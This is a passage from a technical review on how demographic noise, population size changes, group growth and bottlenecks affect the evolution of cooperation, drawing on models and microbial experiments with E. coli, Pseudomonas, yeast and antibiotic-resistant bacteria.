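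The comparison of $\rho_C$ with $\rho_D$ assumes that invaders appear equally often in both populations. If each individual has the same chance of mutating per unit of time, a population of 200 producers creates twice as many mutants as a population of 100 non-producers. At zero cost this cancels the producers' advantage, because $200\times\tfrac1{200}=100\times\tfrac1{100}$. With rare mutation, the population would then spend half its time in each state, and with any cost it would spend more than half its time as non-producers. Constable and colleagues acknowledge that larger populations are more prone to mutation, but leave the effect to future work. Migration between patches favours producers, because their larger populations send out more migrants.

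A fluctuating population size does not by itself reverse selection. Czuppon and Gokhale (2018), in *Disentangling eco-evolutionary effects on trait fixation*, let payoffs affect how often individuals die in competition and let the population size vary by chance. In their simulations with a population scale of 100, a type's chance of takeover was above or below its starting share in broadly the cases that the equations without noise would suggest. Because the benchmark was the starting share, a type gained no advantage in this comparison from invading a smaller population.

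### When large litters hold defectors back

Noise can favour cooperators more directly if defectors' reproduction is more variable. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* describes this mechanism, which works even if cooperators and defectors can sustain nearly the same population size.

Suppose one individual out of 100 is about to have offspring. If it has exactly one, its type's share rises from 1% to 2 in 101, or 1.98%. If it instead has a 1% chance of having 100 offspring and otherwise has none, it still has one on average. But its type's expected share is now only

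$$0.01\times\frac{101}{200}+0.99\times\frac1{100}=1.5\%.$$

A very large litter also enlarges the population, so each additional offspring raises the parent type's share of the population by less. Crowding then returns the population to its normal size without changing that share on average, so most of the advantage of the extra offspring is lost.

In the model, individuals play a donation game, and a higher payoff raises both the mean and the variance of the number of offspring. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which payoffs raise the variance for each unit by which they raise the mean, and $x$ the share of cooperators. The average change in that share is then proportional to

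$$c\,x(1-x)\left(\frac{\delta}{n}-1\right).$$

Cooperators gain if $\delta$ exceeds the population's carrying capacity. For example, with a capacity of 100, a payoff that adds 0.01 to the mean number of offspring must add more than 1 to the variance in that number. When $\delta$ is this large, a higher cost of cooperation helps cooperators, because it lowers their payoff and makes their reproduction steadier.

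Ordinary one-at-a-time births have $\delta=1$ and never meet the condition. Individual-based simulations with capacities of 100 and 200 agreed with the formula. When $\delta$ was large enough to favour cooperators in these simulations, individuals with higher payoffs reproduced less often but had larger litters. The condition requires payoffs to greatly increase the variability in offspring number. Many species have highly variable numbers of offspring, but high variability that affects both types equally only weakens selection.

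In *Stochasticity and non-additivity expose hidden evolutionary pathways to cooperation*, Fumagalli and Rice (2019) find that chance can favour cooperation in small groups if cooperating makes individual fitness less variable, separately from any effect on average fitness.

In this form of reversal, if the population is small enough for $\delta$ to exceed its carrying capacity, cooperators take over more often than expected from their starting share, even when they sustain no larger a population than defectors do. This does not happen in the public-good model when the two types sustain populations of equal size.

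### Many small groups growing at once

Cooperators can also increase temporarily in a large collection of growing groups while losing ground within each one. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler illustrate this in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009) with three groups of equal size:

| Producers at the start | Producers after growth | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 4.5 |
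| 50% | 45% | 3 |
| 25% | 20% | 1.5 |

Producers have lost five percentage points in every group, but their share of the whole population has risen from 50% to 53.3%. The group with the most producers grew the most and now makes up half of all individuals.

Write $g_i$ for the growth factor of group $i$, $x_i$ for its starting share of producers, and angle brackets for a plain average over groups. The change in the overall share $x$ satisfies

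$$\langle g\rangle\,\Delta x=\operatorname{cov}(g_i,x_i)+\langle g_i\,\Delta x_i\rangle .$$

The first term on the right measures how strongly a group's growth is associated with its share of producers, and the second measures the producers' loss within groups. In the example, the terms are 0.25 and −0.15. Their sum, divided by the average growth factor of 3, gives the rise of 3.3 percentage points.

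*Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (2010) shows that chance alone can create the necessary differences between groups. In its model, every group starts with the same small number $N_0$ of individuals and the same share $x_0$ of cooperators. Groups grow at a rate proportional to $1+ax$, where $a$ is the benefit of cooperation, and cooperators reproduce more slowly than defectors by a fraction $c$. An early random birth of a cooperator speeds up the growth of its group, while an early birth of a defector slows it down. The overall share of cooperators rises at first if

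$$cN_0<\frac{a}{1+ax_0}.$$

This condition follows from the two terms above. Chance gives the share of cooperators a variance of about $x_0(1-x_0)/N_0$ between groups, so the gain from uneven growth is about $a\,x_0(1-x_0)/N_0$. Cooperators lose $c\,(1+ax_0)\,x_0(1-x_0)$ to selection within groups, and they gain overall if the gain from uneven growth exceeds this loss. With $a=1$ and half cooperators at the start, they gain overall for $c$ up to 17% in groups of four, but only up to 1.7% in groups of 40.

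*Evolutionary and Population Dynamics* (2011) also finds that the rise in the share of cooperators is strongest for the smallest starting groups. The rise ends because growth slows as the groups approach their carrying capacity, while defectors keep gaining within each group. If every group counted equally regardless of size, the average percentage of cooperators would fall from the start.

### Growth preserves early luck

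The first few births have a lasting effect on a growing group because each later birth changes the group's composition less. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, compare growth without selection to drawing marbles from an urn and returning each with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one marble of each of two colours, the final share of either colour is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

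The review also describes an experiment with two strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that grew equally well in iron-rich conditions. Researchers filled 120 wells for each starting mixture, with an average of about 3 to 20 cells per well. The final compositions varied widely between wells, as expected from the urn model. Some wells contained only one strain at the end because they had received only that strain at the beginning.

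Drift in a growing group therefore produces variation without necessarily eliminating either type. In this experiment the variation favoured neither strain, because neither made its group grow faster.

### *E. coli* in mixed and diluted cultures

Chuang and colleagues tested the effect with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Producers release a signalling molecule that switches on an antibiotic-resistance gene in both strains. Non-producers benefit without making the molecule, and they grew faster than producers when the two strains were mixed.

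In the first experiment, the researchers prepared 12 mixtures, ranging from no producers to only producers, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Across 21 trials, a culture's final size was almost perfectly correlated with its starting share of producers ($r=0.988$). In 19 of these trials, the researchers also pooled the ten cultures that contained both strains. The producers' share of the pooled population had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average, although their share had not risen within the individual cultures.

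This experiment separates the effect of noise from the effect of the link between cooperation and growth. The researchers set the differences between cultures by hand, so the rise did not depend on chance.

In the second experiment, the researchers let chance create the differences by diluting an even mixture of the two strains so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few cells on average. With a mean of 2.4 cells, about 9% of wells should receive none, 21% only producers, 21% only non-producers and the remaining 49% some of each. With a mean of 200 cells, the share of producers would typically differ from 50% by only 3.5 percentage points. Producers increased overall only when the mean was small enough.

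The researchers then repeated the procedure, pooling all the wells after each round and diluting them again to a mean of two to three cells. Producers rose from 10% to more than 95% of the bacteria in five rounds.

If left to grow until they stopped on their own, cultures with 20% and 80% producers would reach similar sizes, and the producers' overall gain would disappear. Regular pooling and dilution prevented this by starting new groups while the producer-rich cultures were still larger.

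### *Pseudomonas* and an accumulating public good

Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018), in *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, studied a natural public good in *P. putida*. The bacteria release pyoverdine, a molecule that collects iron from their surroundings and that other cells can also use. The study used a strain that made no pyoverdine and one that made it all the time, which slowed its growth by 3 to 10% depending on conditions.

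The researchers filled a 96-well plate with random mixtures of the two strains and combined samples from all the wells at several times during growth. The overall share of producers rose at first, then fell and levelled off. In their review, Cremer and colleagues attribute the fall to the way pyoverdine accumulates. Wells with many producers quickly collected enough of it to grow. Wells with few producers took longer to do so, then caught up while the wells that had grown first were running out of nutrients.

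Each well began with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 cells, too many for random births to matter much. The researchers chose the random mixtures to imitate the variation between much smaller groups. Their mathematical model included no randomness during growth. They started it from the measured mixtures, took the costs and most other values from separate experiments, and fitted only one number, which describes how fast pyoverdine accumulates. The model reproduced the rise and fall in the producers' share.

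So once groups differ, for whatever reason, uneven growth is enough to produce the temporary rise. If all groups start out the same, demographic noise has to create the differences first. If cooperation does not affect growth, as in the iron-rich experiment, the differences don't help cooperators.

### Making a temporary rise permanent

Cooperation lasts only if new differences between groups arise before defectors catch up. Cremer and colleagues describe two ways that repeatedly mixing the groups and forming new small ones can achieve this. If mixing happens early, fast-growing groups with many cooperators contribute more individuals each time, which can maintain a stable mixture of both types. If it happens late, most groups have already become all cooperators or all defectors, and cooperation can last because the all-cooperator groups are larger.

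With late mixing, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. Suppose each group starts with four individuals, any group with a defector eventually becomes all defectors, and an all-cooperator group ends up ten times as large as an all-defector group. Cooperators then increase if their starting share is above about 60% and decline if it is below. If they start at 50%, about 6% of new groups contain only cooperators, and their share falls to 40% after one round. If they start at 90%, 66% of new groups contain only cooperators, and their share rises to 95%.

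Without such renewal, a takeover by cooperators gives them no lasting protection. In the simulations in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, altruists could take over a single population by drift when nutrients were very scarce, but non-altruistic mutants could later invade it.

Defectors can create the necessary differences themselves. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, a simulated population of 30 groups shrank as defectors spread and the public good ran short. Many groups emptied, but a few contained only cooperators, and the population regrew from these.

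## When the whole population can die out

When births and deaths are independent, a population can lose its last member, and an empty population stays empty. All-cooperator and all-defector populations are therefore temporary, lasting only until their members die out. Mutation can bring back a lost strategy while the population still has members, but it can't restart an empty population.

### How long a population of one type lasts

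Yu and Li (2017), in *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction*, describe the simplest case. Each individual reproduces at rate $B$ and, if it has plenty of room, dies at rate 1. Crowding adds further deaths, so the population settles at some size $n^*$ and fluctuates around it. Without chance it would stay there for ever. With chance, the mean time to extinction, written in terms of $n^*$, is

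$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n^*}}\;(B-1)^{-3/2}\,\exp\!\left\{n^*\left[1-\frac{\ln B}{B-1}\right]\right\}.$$

The unit of time is the average lifespan of an uncrowded individual. As with the coexistence of two strategies, the lifetime grows exponentially with population size:

| Birth rate $B$ | 25 individuals | 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 71 lifespans | about 20,000 |
| 2 | 1,300 | more than 5 trillion |

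(The values for 25 individuals are exact sums. The formula is 18 to 28% too low there.)

The birth rate matters as much as the size, because a population that grows quickly soon makes up its losses. The diffusion approximation is inaccurate for the population's lifetime, as it was for the lifetime of coexistence. In Yu and Li's formulas, it makes the exponential part of the population's lifetime too small by a factor of 1.7 for 100 individuals and $B=2$.

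### Payoffs that decide how many can live

In the Moran process, 50 defectors remain 50 defectors whether each earns a payoff of 2 or of 0.002, because payoffs only affect who replaces whom. Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations*, instead let payoffs determine how many individuals survive. All individuals reproduce and die at constant rates, and they also compete in pairs. An individual that earns payoff $\pi$ against its competitor dies from the encounter at a rate proportional to $1/(\pi M)$, where $M$ sets the overall scale of the population. If $r$ is the birth rate minus the death rate without competition, a population of one type settles at

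$$n^*_C = R\,M\,r \quad\text{(cooperators)}, \qquad n^*_D = P\,M\,r \quad\text{(defectors)}.$$

Mutual cooperation gives higher payoffs than mutual defection, so cooperators sustain a larger population. Because a population's lifetime grows exponentially with its size, even a moderate difference in size greatly changes how long it lasts. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs $R=3$ and $P=2$, an environment that supports 75 cooperators supports 50 defectors. If births are twice as frequent as deaths in uncrowded conditions, the cooperators last about 1,700 times as long.

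Huang and colleagues considered letting payoffs raise birth rates, which seems more natural, but a population of one type then either died out or grew without limit, depending on its starting size. They also had to include deaths from causes other than competition, because otherwise the last individual would have no competitors and would never die.

In the snowdrift example, cooperators alone settle at 1,000 and defectors alone at 50, while together they coexist at about 964 cooperators and 18 defectors. Cooperators therefore make up 98% of the mixed population, compared with the 47% that the replicator equation predicts for the same payoffs. Extinction from such a mixture usually takes two steps. One type disappears first, typically the rarer one, and the other settles at its own carrying capacity and later dies out. Defectors are rarer here, so chance will probably remove them first and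 return the population to 1,000 cooperators.

Defectors are so rare in this example partly because competition kills at a rate inversely proportional to payoff. The payoff is 0.05 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation, so competition between two defectors kills at 20 times the rate of competition between two cooperators. If the death rate instead fell with payoff $\pi$ as $e^{-\pi}$, cooperators would make up only about 70% of the mixture, and defectors would be much less likely to die out.

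A population of defectors can also last a long time. Its size depends on the difference between the birth and death rates, but its lifetime also depends on their ratio. With a birth rate of 0.6 and a death rate of 0.1, which Huang and colleagues use elsewhere, 50 defectors would last almost three trillion lifespans. With rates of 1 and 0.5, they would last less than two million.

### Defectors who cannot live alone

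McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2017), in *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size*, studied a harsher case, in which defectors by themselves have fewer than one surviving offspring each. In their model, a new generation replaces the old one, and each individual leaves a random number of offspring with mean

$$F_C = f_N\,(1-w+wkx), \qquad F_D = f_N\,(1+wkx).$$

Here $f_N$ is the mean number of offspring without cooperation in a population of $N$, and $x$ is the share of cooperators. A cooperator gives up a fraction $w$ of its baseline offspring, and the public good multiplies this contribution by $k$ before everyone shares it. Defectors have more offspring than cooperators in every mixed population, but in a population of only defectors, each averages only $f_N$ offspring.

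In one example, $f_N = 1-N/10{,}000$, $w=0.1$ and $k=2$. Cooperators alone grow by nearly 10% per generation when they are few, and settle at about 909. Defectors alone always decline. Each run starts with five of each type. At that ratio, the cooperators roughly hold their numbers while the defectors increase by 10% per generation. In about 85% of runs, the whole population soon died out. In the other 15%, the defectors disappeared first by chance, and the cooperators then grew to their carrying capacity. In the run that McAvoy and colleagues show, the cooperators were still present after a billion generations.

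The populations that survive contain only cooperators. This differs from the reversal of selection in the previous section, because defectors are still more likely to outlast cooperators in a mixed population. When they do, the whole population eventually dies out.

Chance is also a large part of why 85% of runs end in extinction. A group of ten defectors shrinks by only 0.1% per generation on average. Even if the defectors exactly replaced themselves on average, all ten family lines would die out within 200 generations about 90% of the time.

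### A supply of new cooperators

Mutation can prevent the population from becoming all defectors. McAvoy and colleagues let 1% of offspring take a random strategy, so one in 200 offspring of defectors is a cooperator. Without cooperation, the mean number of offspring is 0.999 in populations of up to 5,000 and lower in larger ones. The public good therefore has to add at least 0.1% to keep the population from shrinking. Averaged over both types, the mean number of offspring is

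$$f_N\,\big[1+w(k-1)x\big],$$

so with $k=2$ the population can sustain itself only if $wx$ exceeds about 0.001.

Starting from 2,500 of each type, populations with $w=0$ or $w=0.002$ soon died out, while a population with $w=0.01$ persisted with 29.5% cooperators. The formulas give a boundary between extinction and survival at about $w=0.00225$. Just above it, the share of cooperators is 44.5%, the highest any lasting population can have in this example. In a population of fixed size, the share would be highest at $w=0$.

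In McAvoy and colleagues' model, $w$ sets both how much a cooperator gives up and how much it contributes, so a higher $w$ also means more of the public good. This larger benefit keeps the population alive, though McAvoy and colleagues describe the effect as selection protecting the population from extinction. If cooperators gave up more without contributing more, they would only become rarer.

The rescue also needs frequent mutation from defector to cooperator. In another simulation, where only one offspring in 100,000 took a random strategy, cooperators resisted occasional small groups of defectors for a while, but defectors eventually took over and the population died out. Waite, Cannistra and Shou (2015), in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation*, allow mutation only from cooperator to defector, on the grounds that losing the ability to make a public good is far easier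 than regaining it. A 1% mutation rate that is equal in both directions therefore fits people trying out strategies better than it fits genes.

### More cooperators but a smaller share

When population size depends on cooperation, selection can increase the number of cooperators while reducing their share. McAvoy and colleagues show this with defectors who can sustain themselves, again with 1% mutation and $k=2$:

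| $w$ | Cooperators | Defectors | Total | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 4,287 | 5,219 | 9,506 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 5,806 | 13,890 | 19,696 | 29% |

From the first row to the last, the cooperators' share falls by about two fifths, but the population almost quadruples, so the number of cooperators more than doubles. Most of the additional individuals are defectors.

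The share depends only on $w$, $k$ and the mutation rate, while crowding determines the total. It therefore matters here whether share or number defines success, whereas in a population of fixed size the two always rise and fall together. Number is also a better guide to a strategy's risk of disappearing, because a type with 5,806 members is less likely to die out by chance than one with 2,500, whatever their shares of the population.

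### Collapse that needs no bad luck

Most of the extinctions described so far require chance to reduce a viable population to zero. Assaf and Meerson (2009), in *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, a small population tends to grow, so chance must overcome that tendency until no individuals remain. In the second, a population below some threshold tends to shrink, so chance only has to bring it down to the threshold. Populations that depend on a public good often have such a threshold, because a small number of producers cannot make enough of it.

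Defectors can also cause a collapse that does not depend on chance. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, proved this for microbes in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh food and loses some of its contents at a constant rate. The cells can use the food only after an enzyme breaks it down. Cooperators use a fraction $q$ of what they eat for growth and the rest to make the enzyme, while defectors use all of it for growth.

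To hold their numbers, cooperators must grow as fast as the outflow $D$ removes them, which requires $qg=D$, where $g$ is the growth rate of a cell that makes no enzyme. But defectors then increase at the rate

$$g-D = D\,\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is positive and would continue for ever. That is impossible with a limited supply of food, so the two types cannot settle into a lasting mixture. As defectors multiply, they leave less food for the cooperators, who wash out. The enzyme washes out with them, and the defectors starve. Schuster and colleagues prove that both types disappear from any start that includes defectors, however few. Cooperators alone can persist if they start with enough enzyme or digested food.

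This is the most extreme form of the "tragedy of the commons". A larger population makes extinction by chance exponentially less likely, but here a larger vessel would only prolong the decline.

Chance still matters at the end of such a collapse, when few individuals are left. In the equations, the population only approaches zero, and they don't show which type dies out first. Waite and colleagues simulated this with 144 separate locations, each starting with 100,000 microbes, half of them defectors. In most simulations the cooperators died out first everywhere, and all the locations were empty after about 200 hours. Because the defectors had made the population so small, they occasionally died out first in one location by chance, and the few cooperators left there multiplied rapidly.

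Empty locations then helped cooperators further. At the rate of public-good production used in most of the simulations, a lone cooperator arriving in an empty location had a 41% chance of founding a self-sufficient population, while a lone defector had no chance. But defectors could also reach the recovered locations, so the rescue lasted only if migration was neither too rare nor too frequent.

### Yeast near the threshold

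In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) tested how defectors affect a population's survival. Their cooperators were yeast that make the sugar-splitting enzyme invertase, and their defectors lacked the gene for it. About 99% of the sugar that a cooperator releases escapes to other cells. The cooperator keeps the remaining 1%, which gives it an advantage when the yeast is sparse, but defectors have the advantage when it is dense.

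The researchers started 60 cultures with different densities and different shares of cooperators. Every day for five days, they diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium and let it regrow. Cultures that started above a certain boundary spiralled towards a stable mixture with 8.6% cooperators. Those that started below it died out, even though their share of cooperators was rising.

The mixed cultures were less than 10% smaller than pure cultures of cooperators, so daily measurements of density would hardly have revealed the defectors. But when Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for one day, all six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died out. They repeated the test with ten strengths of dilution and found that pure cultures could withstand a shock about five times as strong as mixed cultures could.

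Chance cannot explain the six-to-nothing result. Based on the reported densities, the shock left about 370 cooperators in a pure culture and 31 in a mixed one. With an average of 31, random sampling would almost never leave more than 50 cooperators. A model without randomness predicted both the boundary and the greater vulnerability of mixed cultures.

The speed of the change also mattered. When the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when the researchers first kept them at 1,333-fold for ten days. Pure cultures survived both treatments. In the model, the intermediate stage gives the mixture time to reach a new balance from which it can survive the next step. The experiment doesn't show whether one mixed culture survived the sudden change while five died out because of random births and deaths or because of small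 differences between the cultures.

Defectors may also make it harder for a population to adapt. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* modified the yeast model to test whether a better-adapted mutant can save a declining population, and found this extremely unlikely when defectors are present.

### The tragedy in a real chemostat

In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) looked for the collapse that the chemostat theory predicts. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which the cells can eat only after enzymes have digested it. The defectors were mutants that do not respond to the chemical signal that switches on enzyme production. Each vessel held 100 ml, and about 12% of that flowed out each hour.

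Two cultures of cooperators alone stayed at a stable density for eight days. Four other cultures started with 10% defectors. After the flow began, density fell below the detection limit in three of these and to about a sixth of the pure cultures' density in the fourth. The results support the predicted collapse, but there were too few cultures to reliably estimate how often populations avoid it.

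The experiment also doesn't show extinction in the strict sense. Lynn and colleagues estimate that a vessel still held about 100 million cells when its density was near the detection limit. Even if no cell had divided again, the outflow would have taken about another 150 hours to reduce the population to one cell. Drift has little effect on strategies carried by so many cells, so the observed collapse was almost entirely deterministic.

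Chance probably did enter through mutation. In three of the four mixed cultures, the share of cells that made no enzyme rose to about 80%, higher than the model predicted. Lynn and colleagues suspected that faster-growing defectors had evolved and tested three isolates from each of these cultures. Eight of the nine were fitter than the original defectors. In the fourth culture, the share of defectors fell. The researchers suggest that a faster-growing cooperator had appeared there, but they did not test this.

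Defectors never took over completely in the model or in the experiment. The bacteria make the enzyme only when they are dense enough, so as the population thins, cooperators stop making it and defectors lose their advantage. Both types then wash out together at nearly the same rate. In the theory of Schuster and colleagues, cooperators always make the enzyme, and their share keeps falling.

### Recovery after a collapse

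*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes an experiment that reached a stage where survival depends on chance. The experiment used a variation of the *E. coli* system of Chuang and colleagues, in which producers make a signalling molecule that protects both them and non-producers from an antibiotic. The antibiotic was gentamicin, which kills cells instead of just slowing their growth, so the population shrinks when the molecule is scarce.

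In the first round, the researchers divided a population with 20% producers among many wells, with thousands of cells in each. The bacteria grew for 15.5 hours and then spent 8.5 hours in the antibiotic. All the wells had nearly the same composition, so chance had little effect. The population shrank more when it contained fewer producers or received more antibiotic, and the share of producers hardly changed.

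The second round began with the few survivors. After the stronger dose, there were so few cells that many wells received none at all. A representative plate of 96 wells contained:

| Cells at the start of the round | Wells |
|---|---|
| none | 42 |
| only non-producers | 45 |
| only producers | 4 |
| both | 5 |

These counts are what chance would produce. Nine of the 96 wells contained producers and 50 contained non-producers, so if the two types had landed independently, about $9\times50/96=4.7$ wells should have received both.

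A well with only producers typically yielded about 1,360 living cells after the antibiotic, while the other kinds of well yielded essentially none. Four such wells were enough for the population to partly recover, and it consisted mostly of producers when the researchers pooled the wells. When the first-round dose was weaker, more cells survived, and wells with only producers were less common in the second round.

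The researchers estimated the recovery figure by measuring 45 replicate wells of each pure type and combining the typical result with the number of such wells on the plate. They also followed some complete plates through the second round, which confirmed the recovery. Mutants that resist the antibiotic without the signalling molecule could also have caused the recovery, but they were rare at the stronger dose.

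Defectors helped make the populations small enough for the two types to separate, as in the simulations by Waite and colleagues. But the researchers supplied the wells and the antibiotic and did the pooling. They stopped after two rounds, too early to test the cycle in the accompanying simulation, in which the recovered population produces new defectors and collapses again.

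## Population bottlenecks and the sudden loss of cooperators

In the chemostat and yeast experiments above, defectors shrank the population or made it less able to survive a shock. A population can also shrink because food runs out or conditions turn harsh. Even a population that is normally very large can then lose its cooperators by chance after only a few generations at a small size. Hernández-Navarro, Asker and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Coupled Environmental and Demographic Fluctuations Shape the Evolution of Cooperative Antimicrobial Resistance*, using a model of bacteria that resist an antibiotic, where losing the cooperators is the desired result.

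### Resistant bacteria as cooperators

Some bacteria make an enzyme, such as β-lactamase, that breaks down an antibiotic. Making the enzyme slows their growth. When there are enough of these resistant cells, they remove so much of the drug that sensitive cells, which don't make the enzyme and so aren't slowed by it, can grow too. The resistant cells are then cooperators and the sensitive cells are defectors.

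In the model, resistant cells always have fitness $1-s$, where $s$ is the fitness they lose by making the enzyme. Sensitive cells have fitness $1-a$ when there are fewer than $N_{th}$ resistant cells, and fitness 1 otherwise. The drug reduces fitness more than making the enzyme does, so $a>s$. With the usual values $s=0.1$ and $a=0.25$, resistant cells have fitness 0.9 and sensitive cells have 0.75 or 1. Each cell divides at a rate equal to its fitness divided by the population's average fitness, and dies at rate $N/K$, where $N$ is the current population size and $K$ is the carrying capacity.

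Selection therefore pushes the number of resistant cells towards $N_{th}$ from either side. This resembles a snowdrift game, except that the equilibrium is a fixed number of cooperators instead of a fixed share. If $N_{th}=40$, populations of 80 and 3,200 each have about 40 resistant cells.

In a constant environment this balance can last a long time. For a large population with $N_{th}=40$, the exact sums for a Moran process with these fitnesses give a mean of about 2,700 generations before chance removes the resistant cells. With $N_{th}=100$, the mean is about 60 million generations. As long as the population is large, its total size hardly affects these times. In a small population the sensitive cells are at greater risk. If $K=80$ and $N_{th}=40$, coexistence lasts about 480 generations on average, and the resistant cells take over in 92% of cases. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues conclude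 that in a constant environment resistance either takes over or survives for a long time.

Resistant cells stay rare in a large population because they share their protection with sensitive cells, and their rarity makes them vulnerable when the population shrinks. If they did not share it, they would outgrow the sensitive cells for as long as the drug was present.

### How many cooperators survive a bottleneck

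Now let the carrying capacity switch at random between a high value $K_+$ in mild conditions and a low value $K_-$ in harsh ones. Suppose that $K_+=3{,}200$, $K_-=80$ and $N_{th}=40$. A bottleneck then unfolds as follows:

1. In mild conditions, the population settles at about 40 resistant and 3,160 sensitive cells, so 1.25% are resistant.
2. The carrying capacity drops to 80. Crowding kills cells of both types at the same rate, and the population falls to about 125 after one generation and 92 after two.
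3. Selection changes the composition more slowly than this. The resistant share is still close to 1.25%, which in a population of 80 is a single cell.
4. If no resistant cell survives, resistance is gone for good. Otherwise the resistant cells recover towards 40, and the next bottleneck puts them at risk again.

On average, about $N_{th}K_-/K_+$ resistant cells survive. If survival is a matter of random sampling, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none survives is

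$$e^{-N_{th}K_-/K_+}.$$

In a snowdrift game with a coexistence point at 30% cooperators, the same fall in population size would leave 24 of them.

The formula treats the fall as a single random draw, so it leaves out what happens next. While resistant cells are rare, each divides about 1.2 times per generation and dies at a rate of about 1. If harsh conditions last, a lone survivor's descendants still die out $1/1.2$, or 83%, of the time. The model's birth and death rates give the chance that a resistant cell present before the switch still has descendants after $t$ generations of harsh conditions:

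$$p(t)=\left[1+\frac{K_+}{K_-}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-0.2t}}{0.2}\right]^{-1}.$$

All 40 lines are lost with probability $(1-p)^{40}$, the formula used in the last column below. It assumes that resistant cells remain a small minority, so it is less accurate in the first row.

| $K_+/K_-$ | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives the fall | Chance of loss within ten harsh generations |
|---|---|---|---|
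| 5 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The difference is largest for weak bottlenecks. *Slow spatial migration can help eradicate cooperative antimicrobial resistance in time-varying environments* (Hernández-Navarro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with a simulated run in which $K_+/K_-=5$ and the resistant cells disappear after four bottlenecks. If the chance of loss were 0.0003 per bottleneck, resistance would disappear within four bottlenecks in about one run in 750. The paper gives $K_+/K_-\gtrsim N_{th}$ as the condition for eradication, but the 2023 study used a looser one, about ten resistant cells or fewer at the low point. The looser condition seems more accurate, because resistance often disappeared in the 2023 simulations with $K_+=1{,}000$, $K_-=120$ and $N_{th}=60$, where about seven resistant cells should survive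 each fall.

Large populations can also lose a strategy in a bottleneck. The 2025 study gives $K_+=10^{11}$, $K_-=10^6$ and $N_{th}=10^5$ as realistic values for microbes. The expected number of survivors is again one, so a population that never drops much below a million cells could lose a strategy that 100,000 cells carried shortly before.

### Neither too fast nor too slow

Eradication also depends on how often conditions change. If they change very rarely, the population behaves as it would in a constant environment. Resistance persists in mild conditions, and sensitive cells usually disappear during long harsh periods.

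If conditions change many times per generation, the population cannot follow them and behaves as if the carrying capacity were constant at the harmonic mean of the two values. For capacities of 3,200 and 80 that occur equally often, this mean is 156. There are no bottlenecks, and both types persist.

In between, Hernández-Navarro and colleagues estimate how long each period should last. Harsh conditions must last until the number of resistant cells reaches its low point. If chance is ignored, this happens when the population has shrunk enough for the resistant cells' death rate, $N/K_-$, to fall to their birth rate of about 1.2. In the example with $K_+/K_-=40$, this takes 1.8 generations and leaves a population of about 96. Harsh conditions should not last much longer than about 50 generations, or the sensitive cells might die out.

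Mild conditions must last at least about $1/s$ generations, or ten generations when $s=0.1$, so that selection has time to make resistant cells rare again. This minimum seems too short. Suppose the resistant cells recovered to 40 out of 80 during the harsh period. When food returns, the population quickly grows to 3,200, and half of it is resistant. Selection then takes about 40 generations to bring these 1,600 cells back down to 40. If a bottleneck came earlier, there would be far more resistant cells, and it would be much less likely to remove them all.

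Bottlenecks can also remove defectors. In the simulations with $K_-=120$ and $N_{th}=100$, harsh conditions left room for only about 20 sensitive cells, and resistant cells took over in most of the environments tested. This matters for treatment because a higher drug dose raises $N_{th}$, so more resistant cells survive each bottleneck and fewer sensitive cells can live alongside them.

### Migration between demes

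The 2025 study extended the model to a grid of 400 demes, which are local, well-mixed populations linked by migration. Conditions changed in all demes at the same time. A bottleneck might remove resistance from some demes but not others, and resistant migrants could then reintroduce it to the demes that had lost it.

To estimate how much migration it takes to save resistance, Hernández-Navarro and colleagues compare two rates. Let $y=N_{th}K_-/K_+$ be the expected number of survivors in a deme and $\omega$ the number of bottlenecks per generation. A deme loses its resistant cells at a rate of about $\omega e^{-y}$. Resistance survives a bottleneck in a fraction $1-e^{-y}$ of demes, and each of these recovers to about $N_{th}$ resistant cells. If a fraction $m$ of cells migrate per generation, resistant migrants leave at a rate of about $mN_{th}(1-e^{-y})$ per deme. The two rates are equal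 at the critical migration rate

$$m_c=\frac{\omega}{N_{th}\,(e^{y}-1)}.$$

If mild periods last 20 generations on average and harsh ones 6.7, a bottleneck occurs every 26.7 generations on average. With $N_{th}=40$, the critical migration rate is then about one cell in 1,800 per generation when $K_+/K_-=40$ and one in 520 when the ratio is 100. When the ratio is 5, the critical rate is one in 3 million, so almost any migration should preserve resistance.

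The estimate is crude because it counts every resistant migrant as a successful recolonisation, although some arrive where resistance already exists and a lone arrival elsewhere founds a lasting line only about one time in six. It also uses the simple formula for losses, which underestimates them. Both errors make $m_c$ too small. The formula still roughly matched the boundary in the simulations, perhaps partly because the runs ended after 500 generations, so slower losses counted as survival. In a ring of 100 demes, resistance disappeared at migration rates up to ten times as high as on the grid. The formula does not predict this difference because it does not account for how demes are arranged.

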